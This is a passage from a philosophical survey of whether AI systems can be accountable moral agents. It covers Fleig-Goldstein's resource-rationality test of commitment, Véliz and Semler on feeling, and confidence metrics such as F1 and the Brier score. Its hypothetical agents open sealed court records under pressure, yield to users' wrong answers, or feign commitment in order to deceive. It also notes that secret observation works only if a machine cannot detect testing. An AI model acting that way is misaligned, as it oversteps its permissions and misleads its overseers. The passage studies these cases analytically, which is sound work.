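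Critics might call this "moral fakery", but Brophy is content with an actor who plays a virtuous person, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people often find reasons for their moral judgements only after making them. He therefore accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it doesn't describe how the system reached it.

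Brophy assumes that these systems are not moral agents, and thinks that culpability probably lies with designers, companies and regulators. A system could therefore meet all ten criteria without being accountable for anything, and Brophy does not argue that behaviour can establish accountability.

### Why conformity is not enough

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) makes the most developed argument of this kind in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He thinks accountability is worth having. A driver who pleads incompetence may escape a fine but will probably lose his licence. On this view, a competent driver has a commitment to the rules of the road, which is different from a tendency to conform to them.

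An agent can be accountable without conforming to a norm, because we can blame someone for breaking one. Conforming also isn't sufficient for accountability, since a car whose engine cannot exceed the speed limit always stays within it but deserves no credit. For an agent to be accountable, the action has to be related in the right way to the agent as well as to the norm.

Fleig-Goldstein takes his idea of commitment from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. Someone committed to a norm is prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short of it, and to try to do better. She can therefore be committed to helping people in need while admitting that she doesn't do enough. A commitment is also not simply a tendency to acquire other tendencies, since a person who would easily become addicted to social media is not thereby committed to using it.

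An engineer who wanted to know whether a machine had a commitment might try to read its beliefs about what it ought to do. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that this will be feasible in the foreseeable future. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann's work on probes, which are tools for inferring from a model's internal activity whether it believes a statement. The probes failed to handle changes as simple as negation. Hofweber and colleagues instead treat the probability that a model will assent to a sentence as its degree of belief, but this works only if the model has no aim except the truth, so it cannot account for a model that lies.

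Fleig-Goldstein therefore looks for a behavioural test. If someone recalls twenty words from a list, we know she can remember at least twenty words, even if we know nothing about her neurons. He thinks we can detect commitments in the same way. He does not say whether accountability requires inner states such as beliefs, but he thinks that if it does, passing his test would show that the machine has them.

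### Doing one's best as circumstances change

The test depends on the idea of resource-rationality, which adds the agent's constraints to the question of which strategy best achieves a given goal in a given environment. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy available under those constraints would do better.

This can be put in symbols. For a fixed goal and environment, let $V(s)$ be how well strategy $s$ achieves the goal, and let $S(C)$ be the set of strategies available to a system with constraints $C$. Then $s$ is resource-rational relative to $C$ if

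$$V(s)=\max_{s'\in S(C)}V(s').$$

A constraint is any material fact about the system that impedes its performance. It may be lasting, like the number of layers in a neural network, or temporary, like hunger. For a language model, the text in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) can be a constraint. Given enough constraints, any behaviour is resource-rational. But the tester has to identify the fact about the system that produces a mistake, rather than simply say that the system is constrained to make it.

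A system has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a *meta-reflective capacity* if it remains resource-rational when its constraints change. Suppose a chess program can look five moves ahead and uses a rule of thumb that suits this limit. Someone then gives it enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead, and a different rule would be better. A program with the capacity would switch to that rule instead of keeping the old one and playing worse than its new resources allow. One can also test the program by taking resources away.

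The capacity is *unbounded* if the system remains resource-rational no matter which of its constraints change, and *bounded* if this holds for only some of them. Fleig-Goldstein's central claim is that a system has a normative commitment to a goal if and only if it has a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal. He offers this as a test for whether a commitment is present, and leaves open whether the commitment is the capacity itself.

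He argues that the capacity is sufficient for commitment because being committed means doing one's best whatever happens. A committed person persists when things become difficult and takes opportunities to improve, and a system with the capacity does both. He argues that the capacity is also necessary because a system that follows a norm only when this is easy is a "fair-weather friend".

It can be hard to know whether a tester has changed a constraint on a system. A student who normally takes an hour over a test and does equally well when given 45 minutes has adapted to a real constraint, but the same score on paper of another colour doesn't show that she adapted. Unchanged performance is evidence of adaptation only if the system had to change what it was doing, for example by switching to another method or taking longer to compute an answer. If the tester can't find such a change, she could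 check whether similar systems fail under the same pressure, or whether this one fails when she increases it.

### How to compare commitments

Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the strength of commitments with three vegans. The first eats meat if she is very hungry and nothing else is available, or to be polite. The second refuses in those situations but gives in when she is starving on a desert island, while the third would rather die than eat meat.

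For each person, we can list the conditions under which she fails. Assuming that the first vegan would also give in on the island, the lists are as follows:

- First vegan: {hunger, politeness, starvation}
- Second vegan: {starvation}
- Third vegan: {}

One commitment is stronger than another if its set of bounds is a proper subset of the other's, meaning that the other set contains all the same bounds and at least one more. The second vegan is therefore more committed than the first, and the third is more committed than either.

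Fleig-Goldstein ranks two agents' commitments only when one agent's set of bounds contains the other's, so the ordering is partial. Suppose one vegan eats animal products only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid social awkwardness. Neither set of bounds contains the other, so the two are unranked. Counting bounds would be simpler, but it would rate them as equally committed because each has one bound. They may not be, since there is no general way to weigh hunger against embarrassment.

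Two people on the island might both eat meat, one believing that it is wrong and the other believing that veganism makes an exception for survival. The first is only partly committed to a strict rule, while the second is fully committed to a more lenient one. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that we could tell them apart by intervening. Training in self-control, or a drug that increased her grit, might help the first refuse meat. It would make no difference to the second, who was already following the rule.

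This will not always work. Fleig-Goldstein also suggests showing them vegan documentaries, which might strengthen the first person's motivation. But a documentary might also persuade the second that her exception was a mistake. Both would then stop eating meat, the first because she had overcome a weakness and the second because she had changed her mind. To tell which had happened, the tester would probably have to ask them, but the framework was meant to avoid relying on what they believe.

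### Which failures we can excuse

A commitment can have limits and still be strong enough for accountability. Fleig-Goldstein divides the constraints that cause failures into three classes, which he illustrates with drivers who miss a change in the speed limit. The first driver misses the sign because another car is overtaking him dangerously. His failure is excusable, meaning that he did wrong but isn't to blame. The second misses it because he is upset about work. His failure is forgivable, so he deserves a ticket but can keep his licence. The third misses it because he is drunk, and does the same thing twice more. His constraint undermines his competence, so he should lose his licence.

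The class of a bound on an agent's commitment depends mostly on whether the agent could improve. Some forgetting is excusable because nobody can acquire a perfect memory. A bound is forgivable if the agent can reasonably be expected to overcome it, though perhaps not at once. An agent that cannot improve enough isn't competent. An agent is accountable if all the bounds on its commitment are excusable or forgivable.

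One consequence is that nobody can be both competent and irredeemably wicked. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a person who cannot improve lacks the capacity for commitment, and that others may confine him for safety but not because he deserves it. Many people would find this too kind to the wicked. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that his account does not allow for people who are competent but irredeemable, and invites others to extend it.

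### A test for an AI agent

Fleig-Goldstein doesn't test an AI agent, but the vegan example suggests how such a test might work. Suppose a child-protection office uses an agent built on a language model to write case summaries. The agent has a password that opens sealed court records but must not use it without a judge's permission. The tester gives it the goal of writing the most useful summary it can without opening a sealed record. The goal needs both parts because an agent that did nothing would never break the rule, just as a man in a coma never eats meat.

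The tester first checks that the agent keeps the rule when the ordinary file contains everything it needs. She then makes this harder in several ways:

1. She removes a document, so that only the sealed record contains an important fact.
2. She has a caseworker insist that there is no time to ask a judge.
3. She adds hundreds of irrelevant pages between the rule and the task.

She should also make the rule easier to follow, for example by adding a quick way to request permission, because a committed agent would use it. Finally, she should change something irrelevant, such as the layout of the file. If the agent still keeps the rule, she has learned nothing about its commitment.

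When the document is missing, the agent's best remaining strategy is to summarise what the file supports, point out the gap and ask for permission. An agent that does this has changed its strategy to keep pursuing the same goal. Leaving the record closed isn't enough, because an agent could follow that rule and still fail to achieve the goal by inventing the missing fact.

Imagine that the tester gets these results from three agents:

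| Agent | Opens the sealed record when |
|---|---|
| A | a document is missing, or a caseworker insists |
| B | a document is missing |
| C | the file is very long |

B is more committed than A. C cannot be ranked against either, because long files are a problem only for C. The ranking also depends on which pressures the tester thought of. If she had not tried long files, C would have had no known bounds and would have seemed the most committed of the three. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that any claim about untested conditions is a fallible generalisation, but he thinks the tester's observations establish a limited commitment.

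To find out whether B is accountable, the tester could explain its mistake and give it another case with a different document missing. If B now asks for permission, its failure looks forgivable, but if it apologises and then opens the next sealed record, its competence is in doubt. The tester would not retrain the model between cases, because Fleig-Goldstein is interested in what a system can do once it is in use. He compares this to testing an adult's commitments by changing her circumstances rather than her upbringing.

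The result would be positive if B corrected itself across many new cases and its remaining failures all came from constraints that we would excuse or forgive. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, B would then be accountable for opening a sealed record, and taking away its password would be a sanction rather than a repair.

### What Fleig-Goldstein says about current systems

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that language models already have real commitments, though limited and rather alien ones. For example, GPT-3, an early model, would correctly answer that 3 + 3 is 6, but might apologise and agree if the user insisted on 7. GPT-4 kept to the right answer. He takes this as evidence that GPT-4 gave up a general strategy of deferring to the user because the truth mattered more, and concludes that it had a limited commitment to norms of rationality.

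The evidence is weaker than this suggests. By his own standard, unchanged performance counts only if the system had to do something different to maintain it. GPT-4 may have had a stronger tendency to say "6", in which case the user's insistence did not require it to do anything different. The example also compares two models, whereas the test requires changing the constraints on a single model.

His examples of failure are more convincing. People asked image generators for a room with no elephant and got one with an elephant. When they complained, the program would often apologise and produce another elephant. A system that cannot use repeated corrections has a severely limited capacity, though a single mistake would prove little. Fleig-Goldstein says that newer models handle such requests better but still make similar mistakes.

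He compares language models with dogs, which also learn from rewards. A dog that leaves food on the table despite great temptation has some commitment, but dogs' commitments are generally too weak for blame to make sense. Studies have found that dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong. The look is therefore weak evidence that a dog can be blamed, though many owners take it as proof, and a chatbot's apology may be no better as evidence that the chatbot can be.

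The limits of AI systems also differ from ours. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a program mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Language models may overlook information in the middle of a long text. We know roughly how to judge a driver who falls asleep, but we have no settled attitude to failures like these, even when the system has fewer accidents than people do. Fleig-Goldstein thinks we will have to decide which of them to excuse. Until AI systems can notice and correct their own failures, they depend on human monitoring, and to that extent he does not think we can hold them accountable.

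### Objections to the account

The tester chooses the goal, so she might attribute to a machine a goal that it does not have. Fleig-Goldstein answers that the tester starts with a goal only as a benchmark. If the system turns out to have a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal, it is committed to it. On this view, a system can also be committed to winning at chess, or to something terrible. That is not absurd in itself, since people can be committed to terrible things. To be accountable in a particular domain, a system needs commitments to the norms of that domain, which skill at chess would not provide.

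On this view, a machine devoted to fraud might escape blame, because Fleig-Goldstein would call a machine with no commitment to honesty incompetent rather than guilty. He also considers a system that recycles only to win people's confidence before deceiving them, and he thinks it really is committed to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceive. He may be right, but someone deciding whether to hold a machine to a moral norm presumably cares whether it follows the norm for its own sake. A tester could look for the difference by watching the machine secretly, though this would work only if the machine could not detect the test.

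Agents who find it easy to be good pose another problem. Fleig-Goldstein says that many people would never harm a child for any amount of money, and that this shows an unbounded capacity to avoid doing so. But a decent person who turns down such a bribe does not have to try harder or change her strategy, just as the student did not have to adapt to the coloured paper. By the rule about unchanged performance, her refusal should not count, even though her commitment is surely stronger than that of someone who has to struggle. If we drop the rule to include her, it is hard to exclude machines that simply cannot do the forbidden thing.

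Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, would object that two agents might behave identically although only one was autonomous. Gudmunsen agrees that moral agents need not be conscious, but argues that they must be autonomous and that designed systems generally are not. Fleig-Goldstein's test does not consider where an agent's commitments came from. One could reply that children also get their genes and much of their upbringing from other people, a point Behdadi and Munthe take from Powers. Gudmunsen allows that some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents, and thinks the most promising way to make artificial moral agents is to let them evolve.

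The hardest question is whether the capacity involves any reflection at all. Fleig-Goldstein says that a laptop engages in meta-reflection when it switches to a less demanding method in low-battery mode. He accepts that a smart toaster that ordered bread whenever it ran out would be committed to making toast, and that one might even say something similar of a stream that finds its way around a rock. He sees no sharp line in nature between these cases and ours, only weaker and stronger commitments, and he doesn't think weak commitments make anything responsible.

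The stream has no representation of itself, and the laptop needs only a reading of its battery. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the laptop has some monitoring and control, but nothing that represents a mistake as its own. This lack matters for Fleig-Goldstein's discussion of apologies. Language models often use "You're right" and "I apologize" interchangeably, without distinguishing a new point in a discussion from a wrong that calls for an apology. He replies that they need meta-reflection, which is the capacity "to recognize an error as an error". But his definition requires much less, because a system can stay optimal by adjusting to its errors without recognising them as errors. If accountability requires that recognition, meeting his definition is not sufficient for accountability.

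## The view that moral competence needs feeling or understanding

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes the algorithms that some American for-profit colleges use to find students. The colleges charge high fees for diplomas that employers value little. Their algorithms look for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggest post-traumatic stress. Véliz remarks that such an algorithm does not wonder whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people, and cannot resign and look for more ethical work.

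If a college added every kind of self-monitoring discussed so far, its algorithm would report how likely it is to be right about each person, detect when its methods stop working and switch to better ones. It would then find vulnerable people more efficiently. Monitoring can show how far a system is from its target, but not whether the target is worth pursuing. A second monitor could check the target against another standard, but one could then ask the same question about that standard.

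Fleig-Goldstein could answer that this algorithm has the wrong goal, and that a machine that regulated itself towards fairness would be committed to fairness. But that machine might treat fairness just as the college's algorithm treats finding customers, as a target that someone has set. Many philosophers think that a morally competent agent relates to fairness differently, in a way that depends on feeling, understanding, or both.

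### Gibbard's two systems

Dorsch and Deroy take their version of this view from Gibbard's theory of how norms arose in nature. Gibbard describes two dogs that meet on neutral ground and go through an elaborate ritual. The ritual follows regular patterns, which he thinks natural selection produced because they help animals of the same species coordinate. In a special sense, the dogs follow norms, although they have never decided to follow them.

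The dogs act as they do because of an emotional system that puts an animal "in the grip of" a norm. The animal's emotions tend to follow the pattern the norm prescribes, and they motivate it to behave accordingly. People have this system too. A man who steps back when a stranger stands too close may be unable to say what the proper distance is, but he feels uncomfortable until he has restored it.

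Human beings also have a conceptual system, which depends on language and allows them to represent a norm as a norm. A clerk who knows that her office requires formal dress can ask whether it should. She may follow the rule because she accepts it, or decide that it is pointless and ignore it. A dog cannot evaluate its greeting ritual in this way.

Dorsch and Deroy conclude that a rule becomes a norm for an agent only if the agent feels or understands it. They contrast Jupiter, which obeys the laws of physics, with a young child who chooses not to steal because stealing is wrong. They place animals somewhere in between, and machines that update their models nearer to Jupiter. The comparison with Jupiter is a little unfair, because Jupiter cannot break its laws, whereas a learning system can miss its target and correct itself. They could reply that the system corrects itself by following another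 rule, which it neither feels nor understands.

### Why Dorsch and Deroy think machines have neither

A machine could have the conceptual system only if it were capable of metarepresentation, which for norms means recognising that a norm could be inapt. The agent that writes case summaries for a child-protection office could store the rule "Never open a sealed record without a judge's permission" and check everything it does against that rule. It might still be unable to represent the rule as bad, or as good but unsuited to the present case.

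Dorsch and Deroy say that emotions, which the emotional system would need, have several components, one of which is physiological. To have an emotion, an agent must have an internal environment that it regulates in order to survive, which includes keeping its metabolism in balance. Machines have no metabolism. A computer whose battery runs out can be restarted, but an animal that fails to regulate itself dies. This argument does not rely on the claim that machines have no conscious feelings.

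Dorsch and Deroy do not say enough about why the body is important. The reason may be that nothing can matter to a thing that has nothing to lose. But if the emotional system's job is to motivate an agent to follow a pattern, some other mechanism might do the same job in a machine. Dorsch and Deroy would refuse to call that mechanism an emotion, but they would still have to show that lacking a metabolism makes the machine less motivated to follow the norm.

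Their condition also requires only that norms be felt or understood, so a machine that understood norms would satisfy it without a body or emotions. Neither feeling nor understanding alone seems sufficient for moral competence. The dogs feel the pull of their ritual, but they don't recognise anything as a moral consideration. An anthropologist might understand a taboo perfectly, and even know when it would be unfair to enforce it, without being inclined to observe it. "Felt or understood" is more plausible as a condition for having norms of any kind. To act on moral considerations because they are moral, an agent has to both understand them and be moved by them, and it is not obvious that an agent without feelings could be moved by anything.

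### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz thinks that something without feelings cannot be a moral agent. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. Véliz's moral zombies donate to charity and betray people just as we do, but they feel neither empathy nor guilt. We can imagine them doing harm, as hurricanes do, but Véliz thinks it is incoherent to imagine them as moral agents. She argues that the same is true of algorithms, which already make some decisions that humans used to make and also feel nothing.

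Véliz argues that moral agents respond to reasons as reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the agent. Nothing can matter, she says, to a being that is not sentient, which for her means one without at least the capacity for pleasure and pain. Her example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot is only carrying out an instruction. The person's aching arms are not a reason for it, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what aching arms feel like. She says that for an AI that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers showing their weight.

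Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone to act morally. When we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and may flinch at the thought of an injury because we remember being hurt. We can do this even for kinds of pain we have never felt. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is like. But if someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that it is really responding to her reason.

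She adds that we cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogram it. This was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now, because chatbots often change their answers when users argue with them. Véliz could reply that some of them, like GPT-3 with its sums, change their answers because of pressure rather than reasons. But a chatbot that changed its answers only in response to good arguments would be harder to dismiss. She would then have to rely on the second step of her argument, that a reason has no force for a being that cannot feel.

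### Whether moral rules could be enough

Véliz also doubts that anyone could write down enough rules to make a machine behave well. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot would still be avoiding tears rather than suffering, and it would go wrong again in the next unforeseen case. Véliz thinks morality is more like knowing how to do something than knowing a set of facts. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, similarly argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

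This objection applies most clearly to machines whose moral behaviour comes from rules that a programmer wrote. Language models learn from examples instead, but their training can also depend on proxies. If developers train a model to get higher ratings from people, it may learn to give answers that people like, including some that are wrong. Children also learn partly from approval, and many of them later decide that the adults who approved were mistaken about something. Anyone making the objection would therefore need to show that a machine cannot similarly outgrow the signals it was trained on.

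If a machine could not make competent moral judgments, that would not show that it failed for lack of feeling. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) answers a related argument by saying that if morality resists codification, the difficulty lies in how people program machines, not in whether the machines are conscious. A machine without feelings might deliberate about a new case much as people do, without consulting codified rules.

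### Semler's case for moral agents without feelings

Semler imagines a robot that we can give any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. She argues that it could still be a moral agent, because it could act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

Pain is perhaps the hardest concept for Semler. She admits that the robot would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations. She compares the robot to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. The woman lacks something, but it would be too strict to say that she has no concept of red.

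Suppose Aleks would injure a bystander if he took the short route home, but not if he took a longer one. To respond to this moral reason, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against taking the short route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Semler argues that the robot could do all of this. If it believed that helping a stranger was right and wanted to do what was right, it would help for a moral reason. It could have such a desire because, on a common philosophical account, a state is a desire because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action, and no particular feeling is necessary.

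For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose it is wrong to open a family's sealed record because the court promised them privacy. Someone who understands this can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out from the promise that opening the record would be wrong;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar but different case;
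5. find the right explanation when told only that opening the record is wrong;
6. find the right explanation in a similar but different case.

None of these abilities obviously requires feeling anything. Semler also argues that we often understand the moral importance of experiences we have never had. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters, and we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

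Véliz can answer that the people in these examples have all felt something, and that she claims only that one needs some experience of pleasure and pain to build on. Semler acknowledges this, and admits that her own claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she asks why knowing that pain is bad should not be enough without having felt it.

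One possible answer is that pain is bad largely because of how it feels. The robot can learn from us that pain is bad and draw all the right conclusions, but it must take our word for the badness that makes those conclusions important. It would be like a dinner guest who avoids certain words because a friend told her they would offend the host. She may behave impeccably, and even predict which other words would offend him, without seeing why they are offensive. Semler could reply that she still acts well for a moral reason, because she doesn't want to offend anyone. Véliz's second step fails if that is enough for moral agency, but Semler's robot may not be a moral agent if moral agency also requires appreciating for oneself why the offence matters.

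Semler also argues, less convincingly, that requiring consciousness for moral motivation conflicts with the widespread rejection of psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit. But Véliz can say that we help people for their sake, not to feel good, and that only a being with feelings could care about them in that way.

### Psychopathy and muted emotions

Véliz uses psychopaths as evidence that intelligence alone would not make a machine moral. Some psychopaths are more intelligent than most people. They can discuss moral arguments and report what others think is wrong, but they show no genuine guilt or remorse and have no moral convictions of their own. The philosopher Neil Levy concludes that they are not full moral agents.

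Véliz answers the objection that psychopaths are sentient by saying that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion might also be necessary, and only sentient beings can have them. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so their indifference to other people's suffering may result partly from feeling less themselves.

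This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Semler points out that psychopaths might be moral agents who understand what is wrong and do it anyway. If they are not moral agents, it could be because they are bad at governing themselves rationally, not because they lack emotions. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways, so their case cannot show what the loss of feeling alone would do.

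Philosophers have also compared psychopaths with autistic people. Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy cannot be necessary for moral judgement, because autistic people lack empathy but can still make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes sharing another person's feelings from working out what they are. On the evidence she relies on, autistic people are good at the first and have difficulty with the second, while psychopaths show the opposite pattern. This would suggest that moral competence depends on shared feeling, but such broad generalisations are a risky basis for a theory. *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* argues that theories that focus on whether someone responds to moral reasons have difficulty accommodating some neuroatypical people. It proposes asking instead whether people respond to the reasons we can reasonably expect them to.

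People whose emotions have become muted are a different kind of example. Imagine a nurse with severe depression who gives a patient the wrong dose. She tells him because she thinks he is entitled to know, but she feels neither guilt nor sympathy. It would be very odd to say that she is no longer a moral agent, or that her reason for telling him was not a moral one.

The nurse is a counterexample to the view that a feeling must prompt every moral act. She satisfies Dorsch and Deroy's condition because she understands the norm. She is not a counterexample to Véliz's view, because she can still feel pain and presumably remembers what guilt was like. Her case suggests that moral considerations can still motivate a person who has lost the feelings that usually accompany them, but it does not show that someone who never had such feelings could come to care about those considerations.

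### What a defender must now show about language models

Dorsch and Deroy wrote in 2024 that AI was then a long way from being able to represent norms as norms. This is easy to accept for the Allegheny tool but needs more argument for language models, which can call a rule unfair, explain why and suggest a better one. Semler does not think that simple chatbots are moral agents, but accepts that some existing AI systems can use moral concepts accurately.

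However, fluent moral explanations are weak evidence of understanding, because language models learn from texts in which people explain right and wrong. A model might show several of the abilities Hills describes by adapting an explanation from those texts. Psychopaths can also discuss morality without having any moral convictions.

A defender of Dorsch and Deroy's argument should therefore say what a model would do differently if it understood norms. Suppose the agent in the child-protection office learns that a child is unconscious in hospital. Her sealed record may list a drug allergy, but the agent cannot reach a judge. An agent that merely follows the rule will leave the record closed and say nothing. One that has learned an exception for emergencies may open it. An agent that represents the rule as a norm should be able to recognise that the rule exists to protect the family's privacy,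 that the child might die if the rule is applied here, and that somebody with authority needs to know at once.

One such success would not prove much. A tester would want to vary the conflict, so that the agent could not rely on a familiar example, and check whether its judgement stayed the same under morally irrelevant changes of wording. She would also check whether the agent applied its judgement to its own conduct. A model that readily criticises a rule when asked about it, but applies the same rule without comment during a task, may have learned only how people talk about rules. Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states are also relevant, because the reason a model gives may be plausible but not be the one that produced its action.

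If models failed these tests, that would support Dorsch and Deroy's claim about metarepresentation. If they passed, the defender could still say that models, like the anthropologist, understand moral norms without being moved by them. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that understanding is enough. They would also need an argument like Véliz's, and would have to explain why a functional desire of the kind Semler describes does not count as being moved.

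### Mindshaping

Dorsch's later work takes seriously the possibility of understanding without feeling. "Mindshaping" means the practices, such as praise, blame and teaching, through which people bring one another's minds into line with shared norms. In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) suggests that a social robot shaped in this way could learn to represent mental states, including its own, and to regulate itself by society's norms as they change. It might then meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood. In *The Collective Risk Structure of AI Welfare*, Dorsch goes further, arguing that such a system would represent itself as the bearer of commitments rather than merely simulate responses to norms, and that it could do so without being able to suffer.

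This seems to conflict with his and Deroy's point that a machine has no social self for blame to affect, but a machine might acquire one because people treated it as though it already had one. Parents similarly scold small children before the children fully understand what they did wrong, and the scolding helps them learn. However, children bring emotions to this process, and a robot might learn from the same treatment only to predict what people will say. Dorsch's proposal therefore does not remove the need for tests like the one with the sealed record. The "yet" in the title of his forthcoming *American Philosophical Quarterly* paper, "Why AI Cannot Be a Bona Fide Moral Agent (Yet)", fits the view that a machine could become a moral agent.

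Dorsch does not think we should try to make a robot with self-knowledge. Such a robot would have a claim to our care, and he fears that meeting that claim would leave us less able to look after the people, animals and environment that already need us.

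## Whether a reliability report is a metacognitive state

A robot that understands its own mind is still hypothetical, but many programs report how likely they are to be right. Dorsch and Deroy call such programs quasi-metacognitive because they see the reports as a counterpart of procedural metacognition, which guides even toddlers. Whether the comparison holds depends on how a program produces its estimate, which varies widely between programs.

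### The six capacities

Dorsch and Deroy describe reliability as consistent competence and argue that a machine needs six capacities to achieve it:

1. It takes its own decisions as input, so that it can monitor them.
2. It has an internal model of its decisions.
3. It compares its performance with this model.
4. The comparison produces an evaluation of the performance.
5. It takes the evaluation as input and uses it to update the model.
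6. Its later decisions result from this process of monitoring, evaluating and revising.

Suppose a child-protection office's program usually rates about five reports a week from one district as "high risk", but one week rates forty that way. A program with the first four capacities would register the forty ratings, compare them with its usual pattern and evaluate them as suspect. A program that also had the last two would revise its model, and its next ratings would be different. Dorsch and Deroy mention users of a decision-support tool who thought it unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran it with no obvious change to its inputs. A program with all six capacities might catch such inconsistency too.

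But consistent competence doesn't seem to require all this. A pocket calculator adds correctly, and would have done so with other numbers, yet it never monitors its answers. Dorsch and Deroy say in a footnote that systems that do not learn cannot meet their conditions for reliability, but the calculator meets their definition of it. The calculator does lack a way to recover if it starts to go wrong, which matters for a program whose surroundings change. So the six capacities may be a good way to stay reliable without being part of what reliability is.

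Dorsch and Deroy admit that machines produce reliability scores by very different means from those behind human confidence. Their analogy is about function, since both scores and feelings of confidence indicate how well a performance responds to the relevant constraints and can help to decide whether to change strategy. They use "quasi" to mark what they think current systems lack. They cite an article in which eleven experts said what cognition is, and most emphasised flexible processing that does not depend on the present stimulus and allows causal reasoning. Dorsch and Deroy doubt that decision-support systems have either feature, but they leave open whether a future machine could have genuine metacognition.

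Their boldest claim is that many machine-learning systems are already quasi-metacognitive. Such systems correct themselves during training, but developers supply the right answers. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, contrasts such external feedback with internal feedback, which comes from the activity itself. For example, a name that comes to mind slowly may feel doubtful before anyone has confirmed or corrected it. Procedural metacognition depends on internal feedback. Developers often fix a program's settings once training ends, and a wrong reliability score then changes nothing until they train it again. If such a program has any internal feedback, it is most likely in the reliability scores themselves.

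### Precision, recall and the F1 score

The first score that Dorsch and Deroy propose is F1, which they say is also known as "model confidence". Suppose developers test a program on 1,000 old reports, 160 of which concerned children who really were neglected. The program flags 100 reports, and 80 of the flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of neglected children whom the program flags. If $TP$ is the number of right flags, $FP$ the number of wrong flags and $FN$ the number of neglected children it misses, then

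$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{80}{100}=0.8,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{80}{160}=0.5.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.8\times0.5}{0.8+0.5}\approx0.62.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A program that flagged all 1,000 reports would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.16, so its F1 would be only about 0.28. This makes F1 useful to developers choosing between programs.

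F1, however, describes how a program did on a whole test set, not its confidence in a particular case. It is 0.62 both for a family with extensive records and for a family about whom the program has almost no information. It also differs from the probability that a flag is right, which is 0.8 in this example. Developers calculate F1 by checking the program's output against the right answers, and the program itself may have no access to the result.

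Accuracy and the ordinary area under the curve, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention, have the same limitation. Their example of a helpful report, that a machine is 80 per cent confident about "this case", requires a number that can vary from case to case. Some of the programs they discuss provide one. The Allegheny tool, for example, uses logistic regression, which gives a probability for each case.

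### Two systems with the same record

A system can report a confidence level for every case without giving the user any information specific to that case. Suppose two systems take the test just described. Each flags 100 reports and is right about 80 of them, so both have an F1 of 0.62. System A reports 80 per cent confidence in every flag. System B reports 95 per cent confidence in 80 of its flags, of which 76 are right, and 20 per cent in the other 20, of which 4 are right.

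Both systems are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. B is right about 95 per cent of the flags to which it gives 95 per cent confidence, and 20 per cent of those to which it gives 20 per cent. A's single figure is equally accurate. But suppose a caseworker has time to recheck only 20 flags. If she picks the 20 flags to which B gives 20 per cent, she will find 16 of its 20 mistakes. A gives every flag the same figure, so she would have to pick at random and could expect to find about four.

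| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its flags | 80% in all 100 | 95% in 80, 20% in 20 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Calibrated | yes | yes |
| Type-2 ROC area | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The last two rows measure the difference. Psychologists call performance on a task "type 1" and judgements about one's own performance "type 2". *Measuring metacognitive performance* calls high confidence in a right answer a type-2 hit and high confidence in a wrong one a type-2 false alarm. If we count 95 per cent as high, B has hits on 76 of its 80 right flags, a rate of 0.95, and false alarms on 4 of its 20 wrong ones, a rate of 0.2. The type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold between high and low confidence.

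The area under this curve has a simple meaning. Pick one right flag and one wrong flag at random. The area is the probability that the system had more confidence in the right one, with a tie counting as half. B's flags make 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The right flag has the higher confidence in 1,216 of them and the two are tied in 368, so the area is

$$\frac{1216+\tfrac12\times368}{1600}=0.875.$$

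For A every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. If $c_i$ is the confidence in flag $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the flag is right and 0 when it is wrong, then for $N$ flags

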